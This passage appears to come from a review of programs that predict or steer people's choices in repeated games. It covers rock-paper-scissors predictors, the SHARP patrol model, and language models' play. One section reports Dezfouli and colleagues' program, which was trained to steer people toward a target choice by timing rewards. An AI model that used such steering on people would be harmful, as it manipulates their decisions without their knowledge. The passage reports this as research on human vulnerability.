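Hagelbarger attributed the success of Shannon's smaller machine to its agility. If an opponent who has always repeated their previous choice in a certain situation begins to switch every time, Shannon's machine predicts wrongly once, plays at random once and is right from then on. The counter in Hagelbarger's machine needs four visits to that situation to move from one side of zero to the other.

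Agility may matter less against people, who can keep the same habit for a long time. The match doesn't show which machine would beat them more often.

Breazu and colleagues also wrote a program without the relays' memory limit. It searches the whole game for the longest earlier sequence of results and changes that matches the most recent plays, then predicts that whatever followed that sequence will happen again. It beat each of the two older designs in all ten of their games, by an average of about 113 to 87 after 200 plays. It usually beat people too, but Breazu and colleagues published no scores for those games because there were too few games to be statistically meaningful.

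### Combining short memories in rock-paper-scissors

A program that looks further back through a person's moves can detect more complex habits, but each longer sequence occurs less often. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, dealt with this by running several predictors at once. One predicted the person's next move from their last move, another from their last two moves, and so on up to five. The predictors used only the person's own moves and ignored wins and losses.

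Before each round, the program checked how each predictor would have scored over the last five rounds and used the best one. If the four-move predictor would have scored 3 and the one-move predictor 0, it used the four-move predictor, even if the one-move predictor had done better over the whole game.

The researchers recruited 52 students at Zhejiang University, who each played 300 rounds for money and knew that their opponent was an AI. Forty-one faced the version with five predictors, and 11 faced a version with ten, which looked back over ten rounds. The program beat more than 95% of the students. It finished an average of 37 wins ahead with five predictors and 36 ahead with ten. A student who lost by 37 earned about 44 yuan, while random play would have earned 50 on average. In one game, the program won 198 rounds and lost 47.

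Wang, Huang and colleagues also calculated how each predictor would have done by itself against the 11 students:

| Moves remembered | Possible sequences | Average occurrences of each in 300 rounds | Average lead in wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 33 | 40.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 11 | 44.7 |
| 4 | 81 | 4 | 47.7 |
| 5 | 243 | 1 | 38.4 |
| 6 | 729 | less than 1 | 33.1 |

Predictors with memories of seven to ten moves had average leads of 7 to 27. The researchers connect this decline in the average lead to the limits of human short-term memory. But even if people's habits depended on the previous ten moves, a program could hardly learn them in 300 rounds, because most sequences of ten moves would never occur twice.

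The predictors with memories of two to five moves all did better than the combined program's average of 36. The combined program chose the best predictor from so few recent rounds that it may have rewarded luck more than accuracy. However, the comparison favors the single predictors, because the students were responding to the combined program and might have played differently against one predictor throughout.

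A program can also shift its reliance between predictors more gradually. In Satat's *Mind Reader*, a student project at MIT, 26 predictors vote on which of two keys a person will choose next.

 The weight of each vote is proportional to

e^(−η × total error)

where η is about 0.18 in a game to 50 points, and a confident wrong prediction adds 2 to the total error. One extra correct prediction therefore multiplies a predictor's weight by only 1.4 relative to a rival's, but ten extra correct predictions multiply it by nearly 40.

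### Attackers who respond to success and failure

Researchers have used similar ideas to plan patrols against poachers and other attackers. In a *Stackelberg security game*, the defender first commits to a random patrol plan. The attacker knows how likely each place is to have a guard, but not where the guards will be. If the game repeats, the defender can learn from earlier attacks and revise the plan.

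In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) had online workers play poachers in a park with 25 areas and nine rangers. The workers saw each area's reward, the penalty for being caught and the chance of meeting a ranger, then chose where to set a snare. Each game had five rounds, spread over about two weeks. The researchers recruited a separate group for each combination of defender and animal layout, and an average of 38 people per group completed all five rounds.

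After a success, players chose a similar area in the next round 75.2% of the time, compared with 52.5% after a failure. Areas counted as similar if they had similar animal numbers, distances, penalties and chances of meeting a ranger. This pattern looks like win-stay, lose-shift applied to kinds of area.

Players influenced their own chances of success, which may explain part of the gap. A cautious player who always chose lightly guarded areas would succeed often and keep choosing similar areas, even without responding to results. A player with less consistent preferences might fail and move around more often.

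The researchers built these responses into a model called SHARP. For each kind of area, it calculates a score from the attacks in one round:

vulnerability = (successes − failures)/(successes + failures)

Eight successes and two failures give 0.6. The average over all rounds so far is the area's *attractiveness*, A. SHARP adjusts how much each feature of the area matters to attackers. It multiplies the effects of animals and penalties by 1 + dA, and the effects of distance and ranger coverage by 1 − dA. Here d controls how strongly past results affect the model, and rises from 1/4 after the first round to 1 after the fourth.

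Kar and colleagues give the example of an area with two animals, a distance of 4, a penalty of −1 and a 25% chance of meeting a ranger. Every attack there succeeded in the first round, so A = 1 and d = 1/4. Their example weights give approximately these contributions:

| Feature | Ignoring past results | SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting a ranger | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Animals | 1.80 | 2.25 |
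| Penalty | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Distance | −2.00 | −1.50 |
| Total | −0.31 | 0.82 |

The model turns the totals into probabilities with softmax. The increase roughly triples the probability of an attack on this area relative to that of an area whose total hasn't changed. For kinds of areas that attackers haven't yet seen, SHARP estimates vulnerability from the five most similar kinds they have seen.

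SHARP earned more for the defender than every alternative in all the rounds where the defenders' plans differed. In the second round on one layout, it averaged −0.10, compared with −5.26 for a model that ignored successes and failures. A cautious plan called *maximin*, which makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be, scored −0.18. In that round, SHARP mainly avoided the other model's heavy losses and did only slightly better than maximin.

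The researchers also tested SHARP with d fixed at 1, so that it relied fully on past results from the start. This version did worse than ordinary SHARP but better than the model that ignored results. Both versions combine the successes and failures of all attackers, so they predict the group's behavior rather than how a particular person will respond to their own last result.

### Steering choices with rewards

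A program that controls the rewards can influence a person's choices as well as predict them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan tested this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). People repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and before each choice a program decided whether each square would give a reward. The program's goal was to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over 100 choices, so it couldn't reward the target more often.

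The researchers first fitted a recurrent neural network to the choices of 484 people who had done the task without such a program. They then used this network as a simulated person and trained the steering program against it by reinforcement learning, rewarding the program whenever the simulated person chose the target. When they tested the program on 157 new people, those people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76% for the simulated person.

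The program tended to place rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that square. If the person has an 80% chance of choosing the target each time, they will receive about 20 of the 25 rewards on the target but only about five of the 25 on the other square. The target then appears to produce more rewards, which gives the person a reason to keep choosing it.

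People were easier to steer than they would have been if they had strictly followed win-stay, lose-shift. A person following that rule leaves the target every time it fails to pay, so with only 25 rewards on the target, no program could get them to choose it more than 63 times in 100. Participants chose it 70% of the time on average, which means many of them sometimes stayed with it after it failed to pay.

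The experiment measured how much the program influenced people's choices, not whether it harmed them. A person who chose the same square every time would have received exactly 25 rewards, whichever square it was, so favoring the target was not in itself a mistake. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained programs for a response-inhibition task and a social exchange game, including one meant to produce a fair outcome.

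### Language models as players

Language models can play these games without special training. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested six in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The study used the payoffs and the two patterned programs from Zhang and colleagues' experiments with people.

When the models played rock-paper-scissors against one another, their choices depended reliably on the previous result in 63 of 126 cases, compared with 36 of Zhang and colleagues' 90 people. The true difference may be larger, because the models' games lasted only 50 rounds, which makes such habits harder to detect. Many models downgraded after more than 60% of losses, and GPT-4o and o1 did so after more than 70%. A downgrade after a loss beats the opponent's last move, so the models may have been predicting that the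 opponent would repeat it.

Each model then played three games of 50 rounds against each patterned program. The table shows the average lead in wins:

| Player | Program that stays after winning, upgrades after losing | Program that downgrades after winning, stays after losing |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Average of the six models | 4.5 | −6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 12.3 | −6.3 |
| o1 | 5.3 | −6.0 |
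| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.0 | −20.3 |

Chance alone would typically move a model's three-game average by about three wins in either direction, so many of the differences between models could be due to chance. The contrast between the two columns is clearer. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the models' failure to adapt, since the models kept downgrading after losses against both programs.

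A simple calculation supports this explanation. Downgrading after a loss is the best reply to the program that stays after winning, but it usually loses to the program that downgrades after winning. Suppose a player downgrades after 60% of losses, splits the other losses evenly between staying and upgrading, and chooses at random after wins and draws. Over 50 rounds, this player would finish about four wins ahead of the first program and six behind the second, without learning anything about either. Both results are close to the models' averages.

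Zheng and colleagues also had the models play the prisoner's dilemma. When the game had a 75% chance of continuing after each round, the models cooperated 38% of the time on average, the same as people, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices also depended on how the game was described. It always cooperated when told that the game had a 0% chance of continuing, but only 37.5% of the time when told that it would last one round, although the two games are the same.

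All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. In the 2026 comparison by Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, GPT 5.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models did better than people against opponents that followed a pattern. Those games were six times as long, though, which may explain part of the improvement.

### What limits a predictor

Equilibrium play gives a predictor nothing to exploit. Satat had a computer play randomly against the 26-predictor program until one side reached 500 points. The program was wrong half the time, and the game lasted 997 turns out of a possible 999. People can protect themselves the same way by tossing a coin. Even without a coin, people who choose almost at random, as Sundvall and Dyson observed against a random opponent, would leave a predictor little to exploit.

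Short games also favor the person, because luck can outweigh a small advantage. A program that wins 53.3% of plays, as Hagelbarger's machine did, would be ahead at the end of a game this often:

| Plays | Chance that the program is ahead |
|---|---|
| 50 | 63% |
| 100 | 71% |
| 300 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

These figures assume that the program is as accurate at the start as it is later, but most programs need time to learn. If Shannon's eight situations are equally common, it takes an average of 16 plays for any particular one to occur twice. Dezfouli and colleagues avoided this delay by training their program on other people's choices beforehand. That works only if new players resemble the earlier ones, and the researchers suggest that a difference between the two groups may be why people were harder to steer than the simulated person.

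A person who works out how a program makes its predictions can use that knowledge to beat it. Shannon's machine is predictable whenever the two responses it has stored for a situation agree, and the person can then win for certain by doing the opposite of those responses. The stored responses then differ, so the machine plays at random the next time that situation arises. If the person repeats their latest response, they have an even chance of winning, and the stored responses agree again, which sets up another certain win. By alternating in this way within each situation, the person would win 75% of plays in the long run.

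Few people could do this during a game, because it would require keeping track of eight situations at once. Simpler programs are easier to beat, and the students in Brockbank and Vul's experiment beat several that tracked only one kind of habit. Adding randomness, as Tian and colleagues did, makes a program harder to beat.
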